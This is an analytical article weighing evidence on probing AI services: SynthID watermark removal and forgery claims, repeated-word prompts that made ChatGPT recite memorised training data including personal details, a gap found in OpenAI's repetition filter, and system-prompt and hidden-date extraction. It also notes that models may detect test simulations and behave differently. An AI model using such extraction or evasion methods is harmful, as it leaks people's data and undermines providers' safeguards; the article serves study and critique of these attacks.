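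However, the pattern's recurrence across black pictures doesn't show that the same pattern is present in a street scene or a portrait. The encoder computes the mark from the picture and the payload, the data that the mark carries. Given 200 nearly identical pictures with the same payload, it will produce 200 nearly identical marks unless something random intervenes, even if the link between mark and content works perfectly. The recurrence may therefore show only that the encoder adds little randomness to flat pictures.

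To show a general weakness, the developer would have to find the pattern in varied, ordinary images. PPC Land reports that the project used roughly 123,000 Gemini images, far more than the 200 in The Verge's account, and that fixed elements of the pattern appeared across them. If most of those were ordinary pictures, this would be much stronger evidence of such a weakness. But as PPC Land also notes, the figures are the developer's own, and in September 2026 there was still no independent replication.

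### Detecting, removing and forging the mark

A pattern visible in a black square may not be enough to identify which ordinary pictures carry SynthID. The project advertised a detection rate of 90%, but the same Hacker News critic could find no explanation of how it was measured. A detection rate also means little without the false positive rate, which would again be best measured on Gemini's own pictures without the watermark. If the unmarked pictures came from cameras instead, the program might have learned to recognise Gemini's pictures rather than the watermark.

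The developer's concession about removal matters more in some settings than others. Someone who wants to pass off a fake as a photograph today only needs the current detector to fail. But Google can update its detector, and a later version may be able to read a mark that the current one can't. No update could recover a mark that had actually been removed.

Outsiders can't prove that the watermark has been completely removed, because they can show only that one particular detector no longer responds. Some Hacker News commenters guessed that Google keeps a second, private mark in reserve and offers public checks only for the first. This is speculation, and the paper mentions no such mark.

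Forgery has the least evidence behind it but might do the most harm. A forged mark would make a genuine photograph, perhaps of a crime or a protest, look as if Google's AI had generated it. PPC Land says the structure that Aloshdenny found would permit this, but neither PPC Land nor The Verge reports a forged picture that Google's detector accepted. Linking the mark to the picture's content should also hinder forgery more than other attacks. Gowal and colleagues describe a further protection, in which the company stores a compact numerical summary of each picture it generates and trusts a mark only if the picture also matches a stored summary. They had explored such combinations, but they don't say that Google uses one for public checks.

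### The project marked its own homework

The most serious objection on Hacker News was that the project measured its success with its own detector. A commenter who looked at the code wrote that the project never tested its results against Gemini's SynthID check, and concluded that it did nothing. The objection is valid, though that conclusion goes too far.

Suppose, for illustration, that SynthID's watermark has two parts, A and B. The project finds A in black pictures, builds a detector for it, and then builds a tool that weakens it. The detector's score has to collapse, because it measures only A. Google's detector, which its designers trained to cope with damaged marks, may still detect B. Or suppose that A comes from the image model and isn't part of the watermark. The project's score would still collapse, even though SynthID was untouched. A collapsed score is therefore not enough to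 distinguish either case from real success.

The headline result that PPC Land reports is a 91% drop with no visible loss of quality. The drop is in a property of the pattern that the project itself identified, not in how often Google's detector finds the mark.

The Verge's report makes this slightly less clear. It describes the tool as confusing SynthID's own decoders, and according to a caption under the developer's before-and-after picture, the change was enough to fool detectors. He may well have tried some pictures on Gemini informally, but there is no record of how many he tried, which ones, or how Gemini answered before and after the change.

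Such a test was feasible. Google's help page gives a quota of about ten image checks per 24 hours. According to the Hacker News critic, the project had 88 test images. Checking each one before and after the change would take 176 queries, or 18 days for one person with one account, assuming the quota was the same in April. The test would also need a few dozen untouched camera pictures to measure how often Gemini reports a watermark that isn't there.

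Some other complaints were about presentation. Commenters suspected that an AI had written the documentation, and one replied that this didn't affect whether the work was correct. That reply is fair, and it applies equally to the project's critics, since hardly any of them reported running a test either.

### Tests by other people

The headline of Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (July 2026) is favourable, though it adds that the mark doesn't solve AI misinformation. *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, a French article with the same headline, describes the mark as particularly resistant to edits and compression. This agrees with Google's figures for the version it offers to partners. According to PPC Land, the detector, when set to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures, still found 98.06% of marked ones after the harshest combinations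 of ordinary edits, compared with 55.96% for the best competing system.

However, the designers trained the networks to handle ordinary edits, while the April claim was about a tool aimed at the watermark itself. Someone who knows where the watermark is can remove it even if it survives cropping.

That summer, a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell spread while he was largely out of public view after a hospital stay. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the mark survived screenshots and reposting on several platforms. The watermark worked under real conditions, but this case also provides little evidence of how often it survives, because a hoax that had lost its mark would not have produced the same story.

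*MarkNull* (2026) reported that the SynthID watermark on 20 Google-made pictures withstood a weaker attack but failed under stronger ones. This supports the general view that SynthID can be beaten, but not the claim about black squares.

Most outside tests check for the watermark by asking Gemini, whose answer doesn't depend on the watermark alone. When Google added this feature in November 2025, Kohli and Richardson (2025) explained in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that Gemini checks for SynthID and also applies its own reasoning. *Beyond Generation* found that SynthID raised Gemini's confidence by a statistically significant amount, but that Gemini also recognised its own pictures without it. So even if a removal tool worked perfectly, Gemini might still call the picture AI-generated, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the watermark had survived.

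Gemini also had a simpler fault. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) noticed that when a user uploaded several files in one chat, Gemini appeared to repeat the first file's SynthID result for the rest. Google told the site on 16 July that it had fixed the problem. Until then, the fault could have misled testers who uploaded extra files as a check. In January, for example, The Intercept (2026) tested a picture posted by the White House by uploading the posted file, then a cropped and re-encoded copy, then, as a control, an earlier version of the photograph without the suspected alteration. If the fault already existed, Gemini would have repeated the first picture's result for the control.

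Dedicated detectors avoid Gemini's reasoning, and there is one independent check of such a detector. OpenAI adopted SynthID for its own pictures in spring 2026. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) ran OpenAI's detector on 200 real images, and it flagged none of them. That is reassuring, but the sample is small. A detector with a true false positive rate of 1.5% would still make no mistakes on 200 images about 5% of the time (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Gowal and colleagues aim for a rate far below 1%, because even a small rate produces many false accusations at internet scale. Across a billion unmarked pictures, a rate of 1.5% would produce 15 million false accusations, and 0.1% would produce one million. Larger outside tests will be slow. Google opened a standalone detector to the public in October 2026 (Kohli 2026, *We're making it easier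 to identify AI-generated content globally*), but it bars bulk queries, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*.

The same study flagged only 36 of 200 pictures from OpenAI's image model. Most of the other 164 probably never had a mark, because OpenAI was still introducing SynthID when people posted them. The first marked pictures in the collection date from 25 April 2026. Researchers can therefore compare pictures from the same model with and without the mark, a control that nobody outside Google has for Gemini. If a pattern appears in both marked and unmarked single-colour pictures, it probably comes from the model or the file format. A pattern that appears only in marked pictures is much more likely to come from SynthID, provided that OpenAI changed nothing else at the same time.

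## What repeated words reveal about the model and its filters

A prompt that repeats one word has almost as little content as a request for a plain black picture. In 2023, researchers found that repetition could make ChatGPT output its training data, including people's contact details. This exposed memorized data rather than a hidden layer, but OpenAI then began to reject repetitive prompts, which gave outsiders a new filter to study with similar prompts.

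### What ChatGPT recited

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, examined how much training text an outsider could get out of a language model. They counted a passage as memorised only if the model produced at least 50 tokens in a row (about 38 words) that exactly matched existing text. To choose that length, they looked for chance overlaps in news articles too recent to be in the public training sets. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

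By the usual test, ChatGPT seemed to have memorised very little. The team prompted gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT they studied, with short snippets of Wikipedia until it had produced 50 million tokens. Only 0.02% of these tokens belonged to memorised passages, compared with at least 0.85% for a related OpenAI model that had not been trained for conversation.

Then they asked the chat model to keep repeating a single word. It complied for a while, then switched to unrelated text, a change the team called *divergence*. Much of this text was nonsense, but some was copied word for word from the web. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different memorised passages. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) later put the count at 27,171. The longest passage was over 4,000 characters and came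 from a website's terms of service. The team also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details, and 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised.

OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's training data, so the team needed another way to tell whether the model was reciting that data or inventing text. They merged four public training sets into nine terabytes of web text and built an index that sorts every position in it alphabetically by the text that follows. A program can search the index by repeatedly discarding the half that can't contain the target text, so searching nine trillion characters takes only about 43 steps. This check misses anything outside the corpus. When the team searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 online, compared with 70 in the corpus, so the published counts are probably too low.

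This is much better evidence than the SynthID project offered, because the corpus existed before anyone ran the probe and did not depend on the researchers' theory about it. The researchers also had something close to a control. They took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered, gave the beginning of each to the chat model and a related non-conversational model, and checked whether each model could supply the next 50 tokens. The chat model succeeded for 3.5% of the passages and the non-conversational model for 75%. The non-conversational model had evidently memorised much of the same text, and training for conversation had mostly hidden it in the chat model.

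The output was easy to misread without the corpus to compare it with. Breitenbach and Wood report in *Bye Bye Bye* (2024) that their employer, Dropbox, noticed in April 2023 that repeated characters made OpenAI's models ignore instructions and produce strange replies, which the company took for hallucinations. Nasr's team first saw the odd behaviour on 11 July but didn't recognise the output as training data until 31 July, when they compared it with a public dataset. This established nothing about hidden layers except that any output filters OpenAI was running at the time had let the passages through.

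### Why a repeated word looks like the start of a text

Nasr and his colleagues could only guess at the cause. Developers usually train a model on many documents joined end to end, with a special marker between them, and the model learns to ignore whatever came before the marker. Nasr's team guessed that a long run of one word might have a similar effect. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, found a mechanism that fits this guess fairly well.

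It involves *attention*, the step in which each token collects information from itself and the tokens before it. A language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*, and updates that list in one layer after another. For the token in position *i*, attention computes a weighted average:

output*ᵢ* = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *aᵢvᵢ*

Here each *v* is the information from one token, and each *a* is the weight that token receives. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

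A token therefore has to collect something. When no earlier token is relevant, models tend to put much of the weight on the first token in the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call a token that attracts attention like this an *attention sink*. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) gives two interpretations of sinks, as a place to put attention that has no better use or as a staging area for information the model will collect later. The model relies on sinks in either case. If the first few tokens drop out of its working memory during a long text, its predictions get far worse, and keeping just four of those tokens restores the quality of its predictions.

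To make the first token a sink, the model has to detect which token is first. Yona and colleagues worked out how this happens in Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Attention in its first layer favours tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so all its weight falls on itself and its output is exactly *v*₁, whereas a later token's output is normally a blend. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to the unblended output by adding very large values to the hidden state, and these values attract attention in later layers.

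This test fails on repeated words because the average of identical values is that same value. Suppose *v* is a single number, equal to 5 for the repeated word. A word on its own gives an output of 1 × 5 = 5. The tenth copy in a row, with its attention spread evenly, gets ten contributions of 0.1 × 5, which also add up to 5. The model then treats the copies much like the start of a text. When Yona and colleagues switched off the neurons responsible, the abnormal values shrank for both the opening token and the repeated ones, which is good evidence that the same neurons produce both.

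They found similar neurons in Llama 1, Llama 3 and a model from the French company Mistral, but the first-layer behaviour described here was particular to Llama 2. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested the underlying idea on five models. When they forced a token in the middle of ordinary text to attend only to itself, it became a sink in all five, though only weakly in Mistral's. Repeating words had less consistent effects. In one Llama 3 model, it produced huge values at every position, which subsided once a different word appeared. Two other models behaved similarly, but in the remaining two the effect was weaker and depended on the words. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found sink-like behaviour at every repeated position in two more models, BLOOM and Qwen3-4B.

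### What happens to the instructions that came before

Yona and colleagues also proved a theorem about very long repetitions. Take a text that begins with *k* tokens of any kind and continues with *n* copies of one token. As *n* grows without limit, the model's hidden state at the last copy approaches the state it would have if the whole text were that one token. For a model with a single layer, the difference between the two states is at most

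2*rkC* / *n*

where *r* is the size of the largest *v* and *C* is a constant that depends on the model. In a long text, no token can receive more than about *C*/*n* of the attention, so the *k* opening tokens together receive at most *kC*/*n*. Doubling the repetitions halves this limit. Further layers may magnify the difference, but only by a fixed factor, so it still shrinks towards zero.

A system prompt is part of that opening text. In the notation used earlier, *M*(*s*, *x*) approaches *M*(*x*) as the repetition in *x* grows, and the hidden instructions *s* gradually lose their effect. One would then expect models to ignore the developer's instructions, as Dropbox observed in April 2023. A user's input can therefore dilute safety instructions in the system prompt, but a guardrail that runs as separate software doesn't have this weakness.

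The theorem also suggests that repeating words is a poor way to read a system prompt. If the reply depends less on the hidden instructions as the repetition continues, it also carries less information about them. Repetition isolates the model, which is the part of the formula that someone looking for hidden layers wants to remove.

It's uncertain how much of this applies to a real service, because the theorem describes a limit and real models accept only finite text. A chat template also adds markers after the user's message, so the last token before the reply isn't the repeated word. The match is closer when the model writes the repetitions itself, as ChatGPT did in 2023. The choice of word matters too. In their tests on Llama 2, Yona and colleagues found several words that created no sink however often they repeated them, and they suspect that other factors are involved. With ChatGPT, the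 most productive word brought out training data over 164 times as often as the least productive.

The explanation has a larger gap. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why a model that has lost track of its instructions would recite memorised text, when it might write anything. Divergence alone doesn't explain it. All 12 open models that Nasr and colleagues tested for their 2025 paper diverged, but the largest Llama model among them recited training data in less than 0.14% of cases. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 runs, which together yielded text from only 23 training documents. ChatGPT must have differed in some other way. The 2023 paper speculates that OpenAI had trained it on the same data many times, which is known to increase memorisation.

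### A filter that outsiders watched change

Most of the public history of OpenAI's repetition filter comes from Breitenbach and Wood, whose company used OpenAI's models in its products. They date the filter's appearance to around the time the Nasr paper came out in November 2023. On 4 January 2024, they recorded the service rejecting a repetitive prompt. Over the next few days, they found that the filter missed a related form of repetition, which could make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 output memorised text. They reported the gap to OpenAI on 24 January. On 29 January, they saw the service reject text that it had accepted earlier that month.

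This is unusually clear evidence about a layer that outsiders couldn't inspect, because the prompt either reached the model or was rejected with an error, and nobody had to judge whether a reply seemed slightly odd. The comparison is imperfect because the published example of the later rejection involves GPT-4, while the same text had earlier got through to GPT-3.5. But OpenAI confirmed the problem, and the change came within five days of the report.

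According to users in *Error Code 400 for Repetitive Prompt Patterns*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the error mentioned "an issue with repetitive patterns in your prompt". It came with status code 400, which web servers return when they reject a request as faulty. A language model can write an apology, but the software around it sets the status code, so the error showed that something other than the model had stopped the request, and roughly why. In terms of the earlier calculation about stock apologies, the false positive rate is close to zero, because a service without a check for repetition would have little reason to send this error.

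A refusal in ordinary words is much harder to interpret. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber asked models to copy long runs of a repeated word or phrase that contained one odd item. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 declined 2.55% of these tasks, typically with a short apology that could have come from the model or from a filter that replaced its reply. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 declined 2.89%, and in one case it cited the risk of reproducing copyrighted material. It may have been following a rule, but a model can also produce a plausible reason for a refusal without having been given such a rule. GPT-3.5 Turbo returned nothing for 60.29% of the tasks, and the accompanying data listed "content_filter" as the reason. This identifies a filter as the source but doesn't indicate that repetition triggered it.

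Even OpenAI's more specific error message left out how much repetition was too much, how the filter measured it, and what the filter was for. One forum user guessed that it was there to stop jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. Others assumed that the error referred to the short instructions they had written, but the cause was often material their software had added. In *openAI API Error*, one developer traced the error to documents with large stretches of blank space, and another to a speech-recognition program that had produced repeated syllables from poor recordings. In *Issue with Error 400 "Repetitive Patterns" Triggered by Message History*, a third user described asking a model for a repetitive reply and then being unable to continue, because the filter reacted to that reply when it was sent back as part of the conversation.

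These are anecdotes, and nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a false positive rate from them without knowing how many harmless requests went through. They do show that people who weren't trying to probe the filter ran into it and worked out a good deal about it. An error can also come from a fault in the service. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates with the invalid_prompt error code* (2026) recorded a problem on 29 July 2026 that lasted about an hour and a half, during which some users would have had prompts rejected for reasons unrelated to their content. A tester could check for such a fault by sending an ordinary prompt at the same time.

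### Blocking the prompt or repairing the model

Nasr's team predicted when they published their findings that a filter would not be enough. Their post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a system, from an exploit, which is one way of using that flaw. ChatGPT's vulnerability was that it had memorised a lot of text and could diverge, and repeating a word was one way to exploit this. A filter that rejects repeated words blocks that exploit but leaves both flaws in the model. Dropbox's discovery about six weeks later supported the prediction, because the first version of the filter had covered little beyond the form of repetition in the paper.

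Yona and colleagues tried to repair the model instead. As Llama 2 processes a prompt, their correction records how strongly one of the responsible neurons activates on the second token, where its activation is normally unremarkable, and sets the neuron to that value for every later token. The first token keeps its sink, which the model needs, but repeated tokens can no longer become sinks. The correction also covers inputs that a repetition filter would miss, such as text the team found that triggers the same neurons without exact repeats.

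Across three models, the correction changed scores on five standard benchmarks by between −1.83 and +0.97 percentage points. The team calls this side effect negligible, which seems right for Llama 2, though Mistral's model scored slightly lower on all five. The evidence that the correction works is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which a corrected model kept repeating the word as instructed. The team didn't measure how much less training data leaked.

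The correction prevents false sinks, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. The theorem about fading context doesn't depend on those neurons, and Yona and colleagues acknowledge that models of this type remain vulnerable to repetition. The memorised text also stays in the weights. Nasr and colleagues showed in their 2025 paper that further training could make ChatGPT recite far more of it than the repeated word had, without any divergence. In the open models the team compared, removing duplicates from the training data only slightly reduced the amount of text they could extract.

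The filter was still a defensible decision, because OpenAI could put it in place quickly and widen it within days, whereas a repair like Yona's requires someone to find the right neurons in each model and check that nothing else breaks. The filter caused problems for developers with messy data, which a clearer error message would have reduced. However, it would be a poor fix on its own, and outsiders don't know whether OpenAI also changed the model.

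### Whether newer models still do it

Newer models still make mistakes on repetitive text. In the copying tests by Hong and colleagues, which covered models current in mid-2025, accuracy fell in every model family as the text got longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced stray syllables, and once what looked like part of a web address for a news story about sheriff's deputies. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach. Hong and colleagues work for Chroma, which sells a database for AI applications and, as The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse* points out, benefits if models struggle with long inputs. That is a reason for some caution about their general conclusions, but hardly a reason to doubt that the models produced these outputs.

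These failures look like divergence, but the researchers didn't investigate the mechanism or compare the output with any training data. Attention sinks may not explain all of them. *When More Becomes Less* (2026), a study of how repetitive prompts change a model's predictions, notes a resemblance to sinks but doesn't claim that the mechanism is the same.

Memorisation has persisted. PPC Land's *Stanford researchers extract entire copyrighted books from AI models* describes a study of commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, in which researchers extracted memorised text without needing repeated words. Some developers are changing the part of the design that causes sinks. One approach adds a gate that lets attention contribute nothing when nothing is relevant, which reduces the need for a sink to absorb surplus attention. Kiya and colleagues mention Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and OpenAI's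 gpt-oss as recent designs intended to reduce the effect. These changes may not stop divergence, since the dilution of earlier text doesn't require a sink.

None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of late 2026, and a closed service may be hard to test. If its filter rejects a repetitive prompt, an outsider learns that the filter works but not how the model would have responded. The provider could find out by running the same prompt with the filter turned off.

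## Whether blank prompts expose hidden instructions

In 2023, a bug in a developer's program sent empty messages to OpenAI's chat model, which returned fluent answers. Some were the stock statement about being an AI model. Others read like answers to questions the developer had never asked, such as one arguing that South Korea should not ban tattoos and another explaining why people feel attracted to fictional characters. The developer turned the bug into a bot that posted the replies every hour. tane.dev's *I Think I Found a Privacy Exploit in ChatGPT* (2023) describes how the developer came to believe that many replies were meant for other users, but acknowledges that the model might instead have invented them or recited its training data.

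*What happens when you send a blank context window?* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a similar surprise. The poster's application mistakenly sent GPT-4.1 no user message, only a single line in capitals that looked like a heading. Within three minutes, three such requests produced an email about onboarding forms, a marketing plan for software and a long comparison of two electric trucks. The poster wondered whether these replies were answers to other users' requests. Eleven hours later, the same line produced only an offer of help.

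Both authors reasoned that a model with nothing to respond to must have taken its material from somewhere. But neither model had received nothing.

### What a blank message contains

Even a model running on the user's own computer seldom gets an empty input. *The Randomness Floor* (Hryszko, 2026) notes that the software used in its experiments put a start-of-text marker before every "empty" prompt. A chat service also adds its template, which ends by marking the start of the assistant's turn. The model therefore has to continue a text in which an assistant is about to answer somebody, and answering a question nobody asked is a reasonable way to do that. A forum member gave much the same explanation in the GPT-4.1 thread.

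The provider may add its own sentences to the prompt. OpenAI's published message format for gpt-oss, its open models, includes a sample that starts with the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends), the current date and a reasoning level. These appear before the user has typed anything.

Users of a closed model may find such text only by accident. In September 2024, a developer complained in *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI* that GPT-4o mini was replying to very short messages as if they had mentioned its training. It agreed with one message that its knowledge ran to October 2023, although the message hadn't said so. Another user asked whether the model was making this up, but OpenAI then confirmed that it was adding a sentence about the knowledge cutoff to the system message to reduce the model's mistakes about recent events.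 It admitted that it should have documented this.

This is the clearest case of near-empty prompts exposing a hidden instruction. With so little else in the request, the model responded to the sentence that OpenAI had added. But the same thread shows that the method could easily mislead. The larger GPT-4o sometimes produced the same sentence, though OpenAI had confirmed adding it only for the mini version. GPT-4o's replies alone could not show whether OpenAI was adding the sentence there too or the model had picked it up in training.

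Token counts don't rule out hidden text either. The API reported 11 input tokens for one four-token message in the thread. The added sentence has nine words, too many to fit in the other seven tokens, so OpenAI's count evidently left it out. The 19 input tokens listed for each request in the GPT-4.1 log therefore don't prove that the model received only the developer's line.

### Four explanations for a surprising reply

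Hidden text from the provider is one possible explanation. A surprising reply may also be the model's default, meaning the kind of text it tends to write when nothing steers it. It may be another customer's data, delivered to the wrong person. Or the model may have invented a specific claim, such as a description of instructions it never received. These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What repeated requests would show | What would settle it |
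|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | The same detail keeps appearing, even when the rest of the request changes | A detail the model could not have learned in training, or the provider's confirmation |
| The model's defaults | Varied topics, in proportions typical of that model | Similar replies from a copy of the model with no added text |
| Another user's data | Details that fit one person's request and rarely recur | A matching request in the provider's logs |
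| Invention | Details that often change between runs, though a habit can keep them stable | Comparison with the real text |

Hidden text is a poor explanation for the GPT-4.1 replies, because one fixed instruction would be unlikely to produce an onboarding email, a marketing plan and a truck comparison. The log is also evidence against a leak. If the service had returned another customer's complete response, the log would presumably have shown that customer's input count, but the count was 19 every time. A fault that swapped only the text is still possible.

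The best evidence that the replies were defaults is that another forum member got similar ones, including a script for introducing oneself at a university interview and a Spanish letter requesting proof of employment. That member also set the model's randomness to zero, so it always chose the most likely token. GPT-4.1 then responded to the strange line itself, writing that it knew of no such technology. The unprompted emails and plans were apparently less likely continuations that random sampling sometimes produces.

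That doesn't fully explain the original report, because if one reply in ten were of this kind, three in a row would happen once in a thousand attempts. Something else may have been different that night, such as a setting or the model version, but nobody in the thread identified it.

The 2023 report provides less evidence to examine. Its examples cover topics of general interest and contain nothing private. If a large share of the replies had belonged to other customers, a bot running every hour should have received some that contained names, pasted documents or someone's code. The developer was struck mainly by how often the replies seemed to answer questions, but chat models are trained to write that way. The developer had no way to search OpenAI's logs for matching requests, though OpenAI could have done so.

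### What models write without a topic

Kwon and Zou's February 2026 study of sixteen open models is the closest thing to a control for these reports. They wrote 36 openings with no subject matter, six in each of six styles ranging from conversational phrases to bare punctuation, and used them without the chat template.

The model families differed in both the subject and the difficulty of their text. GPT-OSS wrote 68.2% of its programming text at an advanced or expert level, compared with 27.6% for Llama. Llama wrote more about literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). Such differences can help identify which family wrote a text. The subject also varied with the style of the opening. Punctuation mostly led to mathematics and programming, while openings that sounded like the start of an article led to more medicine and biology. Two testers who think they are sending "nothing"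 could therefore get different default output from the same model.

The exact percentages depend on which model labels the text. GPT-OSS-120B assigned the topics, including those of its own output. When two other models relabelled about an eighth of the samples, all three models agreed on only 63% of them, but the broad differences between model families remained.

The study also gives reason to doubt that personal details in a model's output were leaked from another customer. Most of the social media links in Llama's output were dead or invented, but one sample had links to Facebook and Instagram accounts that worked in January 2026. Those links could have come from the training data. The source of a passage can be uncertain even with an open model. One DeepSeek output was laid out as an exchange between a human and "gpt", and Kwon and Zou couldn't tell whether the model had memorised it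 or made it up.

Restoring the chat template led models to ask what the user wanted and made their answers more alike. Kwon and Zou asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, with and without the template. With it, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver, while without it the models also compared time to mirrors, architects, currency and shadows. Commercial chat services apply a template to every message, so the usual reply to a blank one should be a short offer of help, and both user reports include some replies like this. A model can still produce the wider range of text, though, when sampling happens to pick an unlikely continuation.

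Kwon and Zou tested only open models so that no provider's hidden additions could affect the results. Someone looking for those additions has to test a provider's system, where the output mixes any effects of the additions with the model's own default behavior.

*The Randomness Floor*, from April 2026, approaches these habits by measuring how far a model is from choosing tokens at random. At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability *p*. Hryszko scores how concentrated those probabilities are:

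score = 1 − *H* / log *V*

where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and *H*, the entropy, is −Σ *p* log *p*. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the score is 0 if all four are equally likely, 0.5 if two are equally likely and the others impossible, and 1 if one is certain.

He collected 31,200 generations from seven models, and gave four of them meaningless prompts as well as ordinary ones, including empty strings, random characters and nonsense syllables. Three of the four were transformers, the usual design, and they scored about 0.30 on the meaningless prompts and about 0.34 on ordinary text. Across all four models, the score on meaningless prompts was 87% to 93% of the score on ordinary ones. Empty strings produced slightly more concentrated choices than random characters did. On these figures, a model's output is far from random even when its input is meaningless, so hidden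 instructions aren't needed to explain a pattern in replies to blank messages.

The size of the scores is harder to trust. For Llama, with its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, a score near 0.30 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4,000 equally likely tokens. Fluent text normally leaves far fewer options. The scores within a generation also had an average standard deviation of 0.44, close to the maximum of about 0.46 for numbers between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.30. Scores that spread out must be mostly near 0 or near 1, and those near 0 would mean the models were almost completely random at many positions. Either the models often wrote gibberish or something went wrong in recording the probabilities. If the recording was wrong, the comparison between meaningless and ordinary prompts would be unreliable too. Kwon and Zou's findings come from the text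 itself and don't depend on this measurement.

### The date that GPT-5 knew

A blank message leaves the model free to write almost anything, so its replies are hard to interpret. A correct answer that the model could not have learned in training is much better evidence of hidden instructions. *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reports the best-known case, in which GPT-5 gave Willison the correct date on 15 August.

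If a model without access to the date picked a day at random from the past year, it would be right once in 365 attempts. One correct answer would therefore turn even odds that the model had outside information into odds of 365 to 1. A real model without the date would probably be right less often, because it would guess a date closer to the end of its training data, so a correct answer would be even stronger evidence.

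Willison then added his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, and GPT-5 gave the same date in French. If OpenAI had put the date in a default prompt that the developer's prompt replaces, the date would have disappeared. OpenAI was therefore supplying it separately, and developers could not remove it by writing their own instructions.

Other people later saw the date change with the calendar, which would not happen if it were a fixed habit of the model. *You can't eval GPT5 anymore*, a post from the testing company Andon Labs, quotes GPT-5 mini output that gives the system date as 17 September 2025, while the company's test gave the date as August 2026. The mismatch revealed that the model was in a simulation, and models may behave differently when they detect this.

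*OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes a February 2026 test in which four models were told to behave as though it were 6 February. GPT-5.2 and two of Google's Gemini models complied. GPT-5 mini answered 12 February and explained that the system message took priority. This is good evidence that GPT-5 mini had a hidden date. The other three results don't rule one out, because a model could have the real date and still follow the developer's instruction to ignore it.

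OpenAI has since come close to confirming this. Its developer guide *Using GPT-5.5* advises leaving the current date out of prompts because the model already has it in UTC, the international time standard. The guide covers a later model and doesn't explain how the model gets the date. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* doesn't mention the date, so it's less clear whether the newest models also have it.

Together, these observations show that something outside GPT-5's weights supplied the date. The simplest explanation is a line of hidden text, although a clock the model could consult would produce the same answer. Neither explanation shows what else OpenAI had added. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to openness about significant changes made through system messages, but it lists that commitment among its principles for consumer products such as ChatGPT, and the date appeared in the API.

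### Whether a recovered prompt is real

Willison's post also includes what may be the rest of GPT-5's hidden text, which Tommy Hughes got from the model. Willison couldn't confirm the text but suspected it was accurate, partly because similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before. The evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the date, because nobody could check most of the text against outside facts, and a language model can write a convincing system prompt whether or not it has one.

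Willison tested one detail of the purported prompt, which set the length of answers at 3 on a scale of 1 to 10. When he asked GPT-5 about this setting, it replied that it was at about 3. His question used the setting's unusual name from the purported prompt, which could have led the model to go along with the premise. The match is still some evidence, because a model picking a number at random would choose 3 only one time in ten, though a model that describes itself as concise would choose a low number more often.

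A second version, with the same current date and a shared opening sentence, appeared in a forum complaint called *TO OPENAI*. It includes a knowledge cutoff and formatting advice that the first lacks, but not the first version's scale for length. The version in Willison's post breaks off mid-sentence, and the forum version has a natural ending for that sentence, which is more persuasive than the overlap. If the two people worked independently, they very probably recovered parts of the same text. Neither page shows that they worked independently, and the differences suggest that at least one version is incomplete.

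The purported text also contains a line about "channels", the separate streams for the model's reasoning and its final answer, that matches OpenAI's published format for gpt-oss. We would expect this match whether or not the text is a real hidden prompt. If GPT-5's training used the same format, the model could reproduce the line from training even if it wasn't in the prompt.

In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) reasoned that if many separate attempts recover the same text, the model is less likely to have invented it. They tested this on prompts they already knew, training a small model to estimate whether a recovered prompt was correct from how closely the attempts agreed. More than 90% of the recoveries it rated highly were correct for every model in that comparison except Alpaca-7B, a small model for which the figure was 80%.

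Those numbers should be compared with how often the best guesses were nearly right overall. Averaged over three collections of prompts, between 68% and 95% of the best guesses contained at least nine-tenths of the prompt, depending on the model. For the easiest models, a tester who believed every guess would have been right about as often. Every test also had a secret prompt to find, so the study doesn't show how often the method would report a prompt where there was none. Someone probing an unknown service needs to know that false positive rate.

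Comparing runs can expose inventions that change each time, but a model can also repeat the same mistake. dmarkin's *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06* (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its knowledge cutoff and attributed the date to its system prompt. Someone else reproduced the answer and pointed out that OpenAI's documentation gives 31 August 2025. The hidden prompt may have contained an outdated line. But OpenAI's sample message for gpt-oss also has a cutoff of June 2024, so GPT-5.4 could have learned the line in training and wrongly attributed it to its instructions. Repeating the question can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same answer every time.

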